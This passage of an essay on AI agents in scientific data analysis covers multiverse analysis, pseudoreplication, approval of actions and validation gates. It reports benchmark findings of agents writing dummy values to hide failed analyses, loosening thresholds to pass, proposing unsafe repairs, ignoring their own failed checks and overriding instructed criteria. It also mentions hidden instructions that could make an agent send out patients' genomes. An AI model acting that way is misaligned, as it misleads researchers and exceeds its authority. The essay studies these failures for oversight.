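If many analyses are defensible, readers need to know whether the published one is typical of them. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the *m-value* (short for "multiverse value"), the probability that another defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value instead concerns the results that the same analysis would give with new data.

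Let *t* be the reported result, and *T* the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones. Then

m = 2 × min{P(*T* ≤ *t*), P(*T* ≥ *t*)}.

The formula doubles the smaller of the two tails, so that unusually low results count the same as unusually high ones.

Suppose the immunologists report that the inflammatory share is 12 percentage points higher in patients. An agent then runs all 192 analyses and weights them equally. Only four, including the reported one, find a difference of at least 12 points. The m-value is 2 × 4/192, or about 0.04, so the group has reported one of the most extreme results available. If 60 of the analyses had found a difference of at least 12 points, the m-value would be 2 × 60/192, or about 0.63, and the reported result would be unremarkable.

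We can't tell from either value whether the disease changes the cells. In the original study, with all the patients in one batch, nearly every analysis might have found a difference of about 12 points. The m-value would then have been reassuringly high, even though the batches could have produced the whole difference. An unusual analysis can also be the best one, for example if it alone removes a contaminant.

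The m-value also depends on which analyses are in the comparison set. Miao and colleagues build the set with a procedure they call *Agentic Bootstrap*, in which they run agents with opposing and neutral personas, log every model the agents fit and discard those that fail review. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. Of 897 analyses by human teams, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05 when compared with this set, whereas only 5 per cent would have if the teams had drawn their analyses from it at random.

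Miao and colleagues consider the excess consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it could also arise because the agents tried too narrow a range of methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried, and Gao and Xiao's agents also explored less widely than people did. If agents cover only the middle of the range, an honest human analysis can look extreme. A low m-value is therefore a good reason to ask why a group chose its method, but it doesn't justify accusing the group of misconduct.

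### Counting people or counting cells

Some choices are wrong, and averaging them with defensible ones does not help. A common error in single-cell research is using cells as the unit of replication when the study should count people. The immunologists have 5,000 cells from patients and 5,000 from controls. But the disease affects people, and cells from one person resemble each other because they share that person's genes, age, recent infections and medicines. An analyst who treats each cell as an independent observation therefore makes the sample seem much larger than it is.

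The correlation between cells from the same donor, ρ, measures this resemblance. If each of *k* donors gives *n* cells, the number of independent cells that would carry the same information about the group's average is

effective sample = *kn* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Suppose ρ is 0.1 for a gene's activity, meaning that cells from the same donor resemble each other fairly weakly. With five donors per group and 1,000 cells from each donor, the effective sample size is 5,000/(1 + 999 × 0.1) = 5,000/100.9, or about 50 per group. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so treating the 5,000 cells as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √100.9, or about ten.

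An error of that size changes the conclusion. Suppose the average activity of the gene differs between patients and controls by a tenth of the standard deviation among cells. In the cell-by-cell analysis, this difference is five standard errors, with a p-value below one in a million. But the correct standard error is ten times as large, so the difference is half a standard error. If the analyst averages the cells within each person and compares five patients with five controls, the p-value is about 0.6, which is no evidence of a difference.

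The problem is greater across the whole genome. If the disease affected none of the 20,000 genes and the correlation were 0.1 for each, about 85 per cent would still appear significant at the 5 per cent level in the cell-by-cell analysis. Nearly two-thirds would remain so even after a strict correction for the number of tests. This could explain the long list of genes with very small p-values in the agent's draft, even with balanced batches.

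Sequencing more cells from each donor barely increases the effective sample size. With 10,000 cells per donor, it rises from 49.6 to 50.0. Spreading the original 5,000 cells over ten donors, 500 from each, would raise it to about 98. An agent asked to make the result more precise might request deeper sequencing when the study needs more donors.

Ang and colleagues list this mistake, called *pseudoreplication*, among the errors that bioinformaticians made before agents existed, and they insist that independent evidence comes from donors or experimental units. When Gao and Xiao had agents reassess ten papers from a leading management journal, the agents corrected a similar mistake in one of them. The paper studied something that happened to whole areas but calculated its standard errors at a finer level. The correction raised the p-value of the main result from below 0.001 to 0.15.

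In that case, AI agents found an error in people's published research. The rule to count donors follows from the design of the study, and once a group has written it down, an agent can apply it to every analysis and reject any model that breaks it. The arithmetic is therefore not a reason for people to do the statistics themselves.

### Human analysts disagree too

A defender of delegation might say that none of this is unique to AI. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports that 73 human teams tested the immigration hypothesis, and no two made the same major decisions or got the same set of results. The decisions the organisers catalogued explained less than 2.6 per cent of the variation in the estimates. *Same Data, Different Results* (Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, 2026) reports that nearly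 500 analysts drew different conclusions when they reanalysed 100 studies in the social and behavioural sciences. If people disagree this much, the defender could argue, a laboratory may gain little by having a person choose.

The objection is right that people are too unreliable to justify reserving every choice of method for them. They also have some of the bias that Miao and colleagues found in agents. Breznau and colleagues reported that the teams' beliefs explained little of the variation, but a later analysis of the same project, the source of the 0.028 gap, found that teams for and against immigration differed on average. Both findings can be true because two groups can have different averages even when most of the variation is within each group.

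However, the teams in the many-analyst studies worked separately and the organisers published all of their results, a protection that ordinary research lacks. A scientist with an agent can have it produce the same variety of analyses, read all the results and publish only one. Producing that many analyses used to take much more time and money. The human study of financial markets took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work, while Gao and Xiao's version took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. In the immigration study by Miao and colleagues, a run of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

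Agents' choices may also be less independent than people's. If a thousand laboratories use the same AI model, the method it usually chooses could become standard without anybody arguing for it. Methods also spread by fashion among human researchers, but more slowly, and usually some researchers dissent. But an agent can keep a complete log, while people seldom record every statistical model they tried and abandoned. The objection is therefore a good argument for changing how researchers choose and report methods, whether a person or an agent does the analysis.

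### What people should decide

One response is for researchers to choose every method themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Transcriptomics*, a review of methods for studying gene activity, describes this as the usual arrangement before agents. This is feasible for a single analysis, which might involve about 18 decisions. But it gives little protection against forking paths, because a person who chooses after seeing the results can come to favour the answer they prefer, just as an agent can. It also makes no use of the agent's ability to show what the results would have been under other choices.

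A second response is *preregistration*, in which researchers write down and date their analysis plan before they see the results. The immunologists would specify the quality threshold, the clustering resolution, the rule for excluding a sample, the batch adjustment, and a statistical test that uses people as the unit of replication. Neither they nor the agent could then choose a method because of the answer it gave. An agent can also help enforce a plan. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes a research system in which one agent checks that the data analysis matches the preregistration.

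The plan has to be detailed because human approval of the estimand, though necessary, leaves much of the result undecided. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand, and their agents' estimates still differed, sometimes in the direction of the effect. But when they gave agents one human team's full documented method, and allowed departures that the agents judged justified, the new estimates clustered around the team's original one.

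Preregistration has two drawbacks in single-cell work. First, the group may not know a sensible clustering resolution until it has looked at the cells. It can reduce this problem by hiding the labels "patient" and "control" while the agent filters and clusters the cells, then fixing the plan before revealing the labels. Second, one plan gives one answer, and readers cannot tell whether an equally reasonable plan would have given another.

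*Multiverse analysis* addresses the second drawback. Researchers define a set of defensible analyses, run them all and report every result. Gao and Xiao show how agents can do most of this work. One agent lists the possible choices. A second rejects the invalid ones and selects the method for judging significance before anyone has seen an estimate. A third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviews the code. Reanalysing the ten papers cost between $28 and $96 each. For one paper, all 216 valid analyses found an effect in the published direction, although the typical effect was about half as large. For another, 78 per cent of the informative analyses found an effect in the opposite direction.

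A multiverse is only as reliable as the analyses in it. If half of them wrongly treated cells as independent, about half the results could look significant because of that error. Agreement among the analyses doesn't prove the conclusion either. In one of the ten papers, 91 of 192 analyses supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also detected an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it.

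Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose a different kind of test in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. It alters the data in reasonable ways to see whether an agent can tell signal from noise. The immunologists could shuffle the patient and control labels within each batch. If one batch held three patients and two controls, and the other held two patients and three controls, there would be 10 × 10 = 100 ways to assign the labels. If the agent, free to search as before, reported a disease-specific cell state under 40 of the 100 assignments, its reporting one under the true labels would be weak evidence that the state was real.

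For an exploratory study, the agent can choose methods freely as long as it keeps and reports every analysis. For a claim that others will rely on, it is best to combine a preregistered main analysis with a multiverse analysis of the alternatives. The agent can propose the options, write the code, run the combinations and flag violations of the rules. Before seeing the results, people should decide which analyses count as answers to the question.

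Researchers have reason to keep that decision even if they are not better statisticians than the AI. Gao and Xiao report that the reviewing agents caught the serious coding errors before the human review did. But when they repeated the whole procedure with GPT-5.6 Sol, the two sets of models agreed on whether an option was valid in only 66 per cent of matched cases. They agreed more often about techniques of estimation (74 per cent) than about what to measure and in whom (60 per cent). What to measure and in whom depends on what the study is for. For instance, whether to count a half-activated cell as inflamed depends on whether the group wants to understand early disease or to find patients who need treatment now.

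The decision is also small enough for researchers to make themselves. The 192 analyses come from six choices with 15 options in total, so an immunologist and a statistician could review the list in an afternoon and write down why they accepted or rejected each option. Two reviewers are better than one because the experts in the gut and immigration studies often disagreed. If the agent later finds a reason to use an option outside the approved set, perhaps because a filter has left one donor's sample empty, it can run the alternative and label it as an addition. The alternative should not replace the main analysis until the same two people have approved the change, preferably before seeing how it affects the result.

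## Authorising actions

An agent that runs 192 analyses of the same ten samples uses computing time but leaves the samples and the original data unchanged. Other steps can do more harm. Here, an *action* means a step that changes something outside the agent's own reasoning, such as a file, a bank balance or a patient's treatment. How much control an action needs depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it and whom it could harm.

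| Action | Can someone undo it? | Whom it could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the unfiltered data | Only if there is a copy | The research group |
| Sending patients' genomic data to an outside service | No, because the recipient may keep copies | Patients and their relatives |
| Paying for computing time | Rarely | The group and its funder |
| Ordering reagents | Usually until the supplier ships them | The group, and anyone nearby if the materials are dangerous |
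| Starting an experiment | Staff can stop it, but not recover samples it has used | Staff, participants or animals |
| Releasing results | Authors can retract them, but readers may already have acted | Patients, doctors and other researchers |

Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on how the laboratory works. Overwriting a file is permanent on a disk without a backup but easy to undo on one that keeps every version. The immunologists can therefore make many actions reversible before they decide who should approve them, for instance by giving the agent a copy of the data. They cannot make the leak of a genome reversible, because patients cannot change their DNA, much of which their relatives share.

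An irreversible action may do no immediate harm. If a laboratory robot thaws the last frozen cells for a badly planned experiment, nobody is hurt, but the group cannot process them again in balanced batches.

### Repairs that change the science

Many of an agent's actions are repairs. A technical repair restores the approved analysis, while a scientific repair replaces it with a different analysis. For example, if a reference genome is missing and the agent finds a copy in another folder, it can confirm that the copy is the same file by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If the checksums match, the repair is technical. Downloading a newer version of the genome instead would be a scientific repair, because gene positions and names may differ.

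If the agent cannot install the software version that the group specified, it might install the next one. The result will usually be the same, but a changed default setting could move cells from one cluster to another. The group can check by running the new version on a small dataset for which it already has the old version's output. Until someone has done that, it is safer to treat the substitution as a scientific decision.

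*From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), a study of agents in drug discovery, makes a similar distinction in its records. If a service times out and the agent later completes the request, that counts as recovery from an operational error. If candidate molecules keep failing a solubility test and the agent gives solubility more weight in its scoring, that counts as scientific adaptation. The adaptation may be sensible, but it changes which molecules the project pursues. Ang and colleagues want laboratories to record any retry that affects the biological interpretation as a scientific decision, not as software maintenance.

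Agents often depart from their instructions in this way. In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) gave 12 models 97 analyses based on published studies, divided into 662 steps, and grouped the failed attempts by what had gone wrong. For all but one model, the agent had replaced the criterion in its instructions with its own in 22 to 34 per cent of the failures that fitted a recurring pattern. One agent, for example, tested only candidate genes it had listed itself, instead of the whole dataset. The exception was Grok 4.3, which more often wrote answers from memory.

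An agent can also fill in a missing result by inventing one. *BixBench3* (2026), another test of long analyses, has a category for agents that write dummy or formulaic values into an output file, sometimes to conceal that the analysis failed. A program that checks only whether the file exists would accept these values.

### How an early error spreads

Suppose the immunologists' agent replaces a missing file by downloading an outdated list of human genes that lacks a gene marking one type of immune cell.

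1. The counting program discards all reads from that gene because it has nothing to assign them to.
2. Without the marker, the agent gives a cluster the name of a similar cell type.
3. The comparison of patients with controls produces a list of genes that the agent attributes to the wrong cells.
4. The agent searches the literature on the wrong cell type and finds papers that seem to explain the list.
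5. The draft cites those papers in support of the finding.

Every step after the download runs without failing and is reasonable given what came before. The error also becomes harder to see, because the cluster's name, the gene list and the literature now seem to support one another. If the file were corrected only at the end, the agent would have to repeat everything from the counting onwards.

Even rare errors add up over a long analysis. If an agent has a 98 per cent chance of getting each step right, and the errors are independent, it has a 67 per cent chance of getting all 20 steps of an analysis right.

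Shaked and Nagisetty found that every model scored lower on steps that built on its earlier answers. This is consistent with errors spreading, although the later steps may also have been harder. Telling an agent that its answer was wrong helped only a little. The share of steps that reached the pass mark rose from 15–24 per cent on the first attempt, depending on the model, to 22–34 per cent within three attempts. Some of that gain may have come from agents loosening a threshold until their gene list passed, without correcting the analysis.

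Errors spread more easily when nothing signals them. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools that six smaller or older models were using. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They reported problems in 26.8 per cent of trials without a planted fault, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. Instructing the models to check every result made no difference to detection.

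*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026), a September article in the trade publication BioPharma Dive, describes an AI chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Mukherjee asks what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

In drug research, an agent can pick the right tool but give it the wrong molecule. A safety search then returns a well-formed answer about a different substance. *DrugCoding* (2026), which describes a new agent for drug discovery, counted such mix-ups in runs where the sequence of tools was correct. Three comparison agents each gave a tool the wrong molecule or pair of molecules in 398 to 494 actions, and the new agent did so in 111. A reviewer who approved only the choice of tool would have missed all of these errors.

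### Whether agents stop when they should

An agent should stop and tell someone when it finds a fault that no command can repair, such as a patient's sequencing file with half the data missing. *FlowBench* (Kurjan and Cribbs, 2026) tests whether agents do this. It covers 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and scores planning, fault recovery and interpretation separately, because a good average can hide a dangerous weakness in one of them.

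In the planning test, some requests named the tools to use and others gave only the data and the biological goal. Most models scored at or near 100 per cent on standard requests that named the tools, and the most expensive model, which cost nearly 800 times as much as the cheapest, had no advantage. When the request did not name the tools, every model scored between 44 and 57 per cent. A plan passed only if it fully reproduced one of the toolchains that Kurjan and Cribbs had listed in advance, so some failed plans may have been defensible. Even so, a researcher who knows which tools are suitable can avoid many of these failures by naming them.

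The recovery test gave models broken pipelines, whose faults included empty or truncated input files. Kurjan and Cribbs call a repair unsafe if it lets the pipeline finish while the data remain invalid. For faults that nobody could fix, o3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite proposed unsafe repairs in 50 per cent of cases, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42 per cent. Models designed to reason at length were among the least safe. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly refused in 75 per cent of cases and proposed no unsafe repairs.

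When the models instead had to interpret finished results, they answered 74 to 80 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, and every model declined the questions that the evidence could not answer. Cribbs concludes in *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?* that safe behaviour "is not one skill but two". Declining unanswerable questions is therefore poor evidence that a model will halt a broken analysis.

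Kurjan and Cribbs have a commercial interest in the subject. They work for Entelo Bio, a venture-backed company that, according to Oxford's BioEscalator, released FlowAgent, the software that ran the models in the planning test. They conclude that the software around a model now matters more than the model's size, which favours their employer's business. But FlowAgent is free and open, and they also report that Opus 4.7, without any bioinformatics software around it, planned as well as the strongest commercial system, which does not promote their product.

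*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test of agents on ten common bioinformatics tasks, found similar weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5 completed every step of every task, and three other models had completion rates above 90 per cent. These rates are a poor measure of accuracy because the AI grader prioritised evidence that the pipeline had finished. When an agent using GPT-5.2 ran each task four times, its final results overlapped by only 43 per cent on average.

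Fa and colleagues then tampered with the tasks. When they corrupted an input file, the agent detected the problem in seven of the ten tasks but carried on anyway in four of those seven. In a task on cystic fibrosis, they scrambled the sample information, and the agent continued without reporting the problem and produced incorrect results. When they added decoy files, the agent wrongly used them in two tasks, once because it had loaded every file with a certain ending. Padding the instructions with irrelevant text reduced the number of completed steps by 28 per cent. They ran each test only once per task, so the counts are rough.

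Newer models still have trouble stopping. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in October, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. An agent can look safe on a refusal test by refusing everything, so the benchmark uses pairs of tasks that reach the same point in an analysis with different data. The agent should continue in one task and stop or change course in the other. For example, it should not analyse variation in a factory's products if its own check shows that the measuring gauge is unreliable.

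The agents made the right decision in 92 per cent of cases where they should have continued, but in 19 per cent of cases where they should not have. In 272 of the decisions where they should not have continued, the agent had correctly reported the result of the check, yet in 201 of these it still took the wrong course. Peng and colleagues counted a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent's report ignored the result, which makes the agents look worse than their reports alone would. Even so, experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that 47 per cent relied on invalid evidence, with a margin of error from 31 to 61 per cent.

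Some agents did better when told they were allowed to stop. The top-ranked model's share of correct decisions not to continue rose from 23 to 79 per cent, but it also became more likely to stop when it should have continued. Fable 5.1 improved from 17 to 44 per cent without becoming more likely to stop wrongly. These tasks come from industry, so the percentages may not apply to biology. But an agent in the ten-person study could fail in the same way, by reporting that disease and batch coincide and then comparing patients with controls anyway.

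### Actions that need someone else's permission

A laboratory cannot authorise some actions on its own. Controlled-access repositories, including those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), release people's genomic data only to approved researchers for an approved purpose. An agent that runs on a company's servers may send part of the data there each time it inspects a table. This may break the terms of access, depending on the data agreement and the contract with the company, so a researcher has to check both before the agent opens the files.

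One solution is to run a model on the laboratory's own computers. In Fa and colleagues' tests, the best downloadable model completed 82.5 per cent of the steps, compared with 100 per cent for the best commercial one, though local models have improved since then. Ang and colleagues point out that running a model locally does not by itself limit which files it can read, or make the software it installs safe. An agent may also come across instructions hidden in a software repository or a dataset's description. If it can read patients' genomes and use the internet, those instructions could lead it to send the genomes out.

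Research on people, animals or dangerous organisms needs approval from a committee. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) describes the three kinds of committee found at American institutions.

- **Institutional review boards** protect the rights and welfare of human participants.
- **Institutional biosafety committees** review work with engineered genetic material and assess the risks to staff, the public and the environment.
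- **Institutional animal care and use committees** check that researchers have justified the species and number of animals, and have planned to limit pain.

Each committee approves a particular plan, and an agent that revises its plan can easily go beyond what the committee approved. Suppose the immunologists' agent works out that a second blood sample from each patient would rescue the study. With access to the clinic's calendar, it could book the appointments that afternoon. But if the patients consented to one sample and the board approved one, a second would need the board's approval and the patients' consent, and the head of the laboratory cannot waive either.

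Biosafety committees face a similar problem when an agent controls laboratory robots, because a change to the agent's plan can become a physical experiment within minutes. The stakes are highest for work that makes an infectious organism more harmful or easier to transmit. A US executive order of May 2025 labelled such work "dangerous gain-of-function research" if it could have significant consequences for society, and called for the government to revise or replace its oversight policy. For this kind of work, a laboratory should not let an agent make any change to the approved protocol by itself, even one that looks like a technical repair. For instance, replacing an unavailable strain of virus with a similar one could change what the experiment creates.

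### Who decides in ethics and biosafety review

Agents that can draft a study plan can also review one, but Hosseini and colleagues argue that an agent should never make the final decision. Their main argument resembles the case for having humans set a study's aim. Review involves value judgements, such as how much risk to participants the expected knowledge would justify, and someone who understands the stakes and can answer for the decision should make them.

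They add that mistakes in review are unusually dangerous. Journals can retract a bad paper after readers find the error, but committees do not publish the plans they review, so an error may go unnoticed until it hurts someone. They cite Ellen Roche, who died in a trial at Johns Hopkins University. Federal investigators attributed her death partly to an inadequate review of the literature on the study drug's risks.

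But she died long before current AI, and people carried out that inadequate review. Committees also disagree with one another, and some work through checklists that they do not fully understand. Hosseini and colleagues concede all this, but reply that human failings cannot justify tools that introduce more errors, or different ones. That reply is incomplete, because a tool could introduce some new errors and still prevent more than it caused. Their evidence that current tools are poor is also limited, and more capable models may do much better. In the preliminary review they cite, only five of 42 chatbots for preparing ethics applications could describe a review board's role, the research it reviews and the usual requirements for consent.

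The arguments from accountability and representation would both still hold after such an improvement. An American biosafety committee must include at least two local people with no ties to the institution, to represent the surrounding community. An AI system could not consent to risks on that community's behalf, even if it estimated every risk correctly.

Hosseini and colleagues would allow some use of AI in review, which is slow and expensive. One leading American centre told them that its review board cost about $4.5 million in 2024. An AI tool could find missing sections in an application, as researchers at the University of Pittsburgh have tried with animal studies. It could also look for issues the committee missed, after the committee has finished its own review. The order matters because members who read an AI summary first may examine the application less closely. Hosseini and colleagues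 also warn against using models from the same company to draft and review an application, since the models may share a bias.

### Approving each action or setting limits

Laboratories still have to decide how to control the many actions that no committee reviews. The simplest rule is to have a person approve every one, but this is slow, and asking for more approvals can make each one less useful. The most active agent in Shaked and Nagisetty's study used its tools about 350 times per task. At 30 seconds each, approvals would take nearly three hours, and someone would have to be available throughout. Most requests would be to open a file or draw a plot, and a reviewer who has approved 200 of those in a row may well approve a request to overwrite the raw data too.

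The alternative is a standing permission, in which the group decides once what the agent may do and the computer system blocks everything else. The system can make the original data read-only, allow only certain commands, keep passwords from the agent and cap its spending. The cap should apply to the total as well as to each purchase, or the agent could spend the whole grant in small orders. Ang and colleagues ask developers to report such controls one by one, because users learn very little from a general claim that a system is secure.

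A hard limit works even when neither the agent nor a reviewer notices the problem. Separate programs can also check the analysis itself, for example by confirming that an input file is complete before the next step begins. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that checks individual operations in this way while an agent analyses data. On three benchmarks, RADAR raised the agents' scores and reduced both undetected errors and failures to deliver an answer.

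Technical limits can enforce only rules that someone has thought of and can state exactly. A program can block a file transfer, but it cannot determine whether "disease-specific" fairly describes a cluster. Peng and colleagues point out that a system also cannot withhold data until the agent has passed a check if the check and the forbidden analysis need the same data.

The ten-person study has this difficulty, because the agent needs the labels "patient" and "control" both to check the batches and to make the invalid comparison. The group could get around it by having a separate program hold the labels, count the patients and controls in each batch, and release the labels to the agent only if each batch contained both. With all the patients in one batch, the agent would never receive the labels and could not make the comparison.

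The best arrangement for most laboratories is to let the agent take reversible actions that affect only the group's own files without asking each time, and to require approval for everything else. In the ten-person study, the agent could filter copies of the data, correct file paths and redraw plots without asking. It would need approval to change the reference genome, order reagents, send data outside the laboratory or post a draft online. That might mean five or six requests in a project, few enough for someone to read each one properly.

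Each approval should also cover one specific action. For a data transfer, the reviewer should see which files the agent will send, to whom and for what purpose, and the system should block the transfer if any of these changes after approval. Approval to "share the results with our collaborators" would leave the agent to decide whether the results include the patients' genomes.

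## Drawing conclusions

An agent can obey every limit on its actions and still make a false claim. In the ten-person study, it could leave the original data untouched, send nothing outside the laboratory, and wrongly report a disease-specific immune-cell state. So someone has to decide how much the paper may claim.

### From an output to a recommendation

The immunologists' paper could make five kinds of claim about the same cells.

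| Claim | Example | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The program put 900 cells in cluster 7. | The program ran correctly on the right files. |
| Observation | Cluster 7 contains intact, activated immune cells. | The marker genes agree, and the cells are not doublets or dying cells. |
| Association | People with the disease have more of these cells. | A comparison of enough people, not cells, separates the disease from the batch and other differences. |
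| Mechanism | These cells help to cause the disease. | An experiment changes the cells and measures what happens to the disease. |
| Clinical recommendation | Doctors should test patients for these cells. | A study of new patients shows that testing improves their care. |

One paragraph of a paper can contain several of these claims, and Ang and colleagues argue that each needs its own evidence. A well-supported observation does not make the mechanism proposed in the next sentence any more likely.

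Doctors can reasonably recommend a drug that works in good trials even if nobody knows how it works. But knowing how a drug works cannot replace a trial, because a drug that acts on the right cells may still fail to help patients, or may harm them.

Agents often go wrong when they infer a mechanism from an association. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reach sound conclusions from single-cell data. In one task, agents compared melanoma cells attached to T cells, a kind of immune cell, with melanoma cells found alone. Immune-response genes were more active in the attached cells. Those genes might have made the tumour cells more likely to bind T cells, or contact with T cells might have switched the genes on. Some of the RNA might also have come from the T cells. The data could not show which, so a correct answer had to leave the direction of causation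 open. None of the 17 combinations of model and software passed this task. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 4.8, passed 25.4 per cent of its runs across all 21 tasks.

Software can block some of these overstatements. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes Brain Researcher, a platform for analysing brain scans that limits the wording of a claim according to the evidence behind it. If a result is an association in one dataset, the platform blocks any causal claim and allows only an exploratory association or one limited to that dataset. The rule is useful but would not be enough for the ten-person study. It would allow "In this dataset, the disease was associated with an unusual cell state", which most readers would still take as a finding about the disease.

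### Five validation gates

Ang and colleagues propose five *validation gates*, which are checks that a claim must pass before it appears in a paper. These differ from approval gates, although some also need a person's approval.

| Gate | What to check | What failure should forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Output files are complete, values are plausible, and the log shows every retry | Any interpretation of the affected output |
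| Design | The samples can answer the question | Any claim that depends on the flawed comparison |
| Inference | The statistical model suits the study, and the uncertainty is realistic | Presenting the result as confirmed or causal |
| Biological | Controls worked, and someone has looked for contradictory evidence | A cell identity or mechanism that is merely plausible |
| External | New samples, another method or an experiment supports the claim | Calling the result a validated biomarker or basing treatment on it |

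No single numerical standard suits every study, so Ang and colleagues want researchers to set the criteria for each gate before they interpret the result. Software can handle most execution checks. A specialist in the field should approve the choice of samples and the main comparison, and a statistician may need to review important statistical claims. Researchers should repeat a check after an important change, such as a change to the dataset or the statistical model, but not after every command.

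When a claim fails a gate, Ang and colleagues want the agent to practise *calibrated abstention*, which means withholding only what the failure rules out. For example, an association that nobody has tested in new patients can appear in a paper as an association, but not as a diagnostic test. The agent should record which gate the claim failed, what evidence was missing and what it may still report.

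Ang and colleagues apply the gates to a hypothetical study almost identical to the immunologists'. It passes the execution gate because the files are valid and the code ran. It fails the design gate because disease and batch coincide, and the inference gate because the agent counted cells as independent observations.

The biological gate is less clear. The immunologists' agent found papers linking several of its genes to inflammation, but these may look more independent than they are, because the agent searched for them after it had its gene list. Pham and Hy distinguish existing evidence from a new test of what an analysis produced, and these papers are existing evidence. The agent should also have looked for signs that it was wrong, such as marker genes from two incompatible cell types, which would suggest doublets. Nobody has attempted the external gate.

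If the cells turn out to be intact single cells, the strongest sentence the data support is something like this:

> One cluster of immune cells came almost entirely from the five patients, but we processed all the patients' samples in one batch and all the controls' in another, so we cannot tell whether the disease or the processing explains it.

The sentence reports an observation and explains why the study cannot support a stronger conclusion. It uses "cluster" because "state" would imply a biological identity that the group has not established. It leaves out the p-values, which came from counting cells. If the cluster appeared at only two of twelve clustering settings, the sentence should mention that too.

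### Two infections in one hospital

In the second hypothetical case from Ang and colleagues, an agent analyzes two bacterial isolates from a hospital, which are samples of bacteria grown in a laboratory. It has to determine whether the infection recently spread from one patient to another and whether the bacteria resist important antibiotics. The agent compares the two genomes, finds a short genetic distance between them, and detects a resistance gene. It then reports that the infection probably spread on the ward and that the bacteria are resistant.

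The workflow finished without an error, but one of the assembled genomes is contaminated with other DNA. The two genomes also come from different laboratory and computing procedures, and the reference genome is only distantly related to one of them. Any of these problems could distort the measured genetic distance between the two genomes. If the resistance gene is in the contaminated genome, it may belong to another organism.

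Even clean genomes would not establish either conclusion. A resistance gene predicts resistance, but a laboratory has to check whether the antibiotic stops the bacteria growing. Similar genomes suggest that the infections are related, but both patients could have caught them from a third person. To support the claim that one patient infected the other, investigators need to know when and where each was infected and whether the two had contact. Samples from other patients or from the ward would also help.

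For now, the agent may report only that it detected a known resistance gene and a short distance between two genomes, at least one of which must be redone. Unlike the immunologists, the hospital may not be able to wait for better evidence. It could reasonably move the patients to separate rooms that afternoon, even though nobody should yet write that one infected the other. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends partly on what people will do with the conclusion.

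### How sure is sure enough

Philosophers use the term *inductive risk* for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, considered together with the consequences of each error. Richard Rudner made the classic argument about it in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953).

1. Evidence never completely settles a scientific hypothesis.
2. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
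3. How strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.
5. Therefore accepting a hypothesis is partly a value judgement.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is sound. We rightly demand more evidence about the drug. Critics of earlier arguments about values in science had replied that scientists use values only before the research begins, for instance when they choose a problem. This reply does not apply to Rudner's argument, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of the research itself.

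The third premise matters most here, and everyday institutions already follow it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of cold fusion, quotes this example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000.

A simple rule makes the premise exact. Let *p* be the probability that a hypothesis is true, C_FP the cost of a false positive (accepting it when it is false) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (rejecting it when it is true). Accepting the hypothesis has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

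*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose the hospital judges that missing an outbreak would be nine times as bad as isolating two patients unnecessarily. It should then act as if the infection is spreading once the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. A company considering a blood test based on the immunologists' cells might judge a false positive to be nine times as bad as a false negative, because a false positive would lead healthy people to take a drug they do not need. Its threshold would be 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent. If each hypothesis had a 30 per cent chance of being true, the hospital should act and the company should not.

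The rule assumes only two options, but researchers can often get more evidence. Suppose a further experiment would settle the company's question but count as a loss of 0.5 on the same scale. Accepting the hypothesis then has the lowest expected loss only if its probability is above about 0.94, and rejecting it only if its probability is below 0.5. Between those values, researchers minimize expected loss by withholding the claim and running the experiment.

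The usual 5 per cent threshold for p-values also reflects a choice about which errors to tolerate, although the *p* in this rule is not a p-value. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels. If an agent uses 5 per cent because most papers do, nobody in the laboratory has chosen which errors to tolerate.

### Could scientists just report the probability?

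In the best-known reply to Rudner, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. This is attractive because one finding can have many uses, which may need different thresholds. A laboratory choosing its next experiment might act on a 20 per cent chance that the immunologists are right, while a company developing a blood test should demand a much higher probability.

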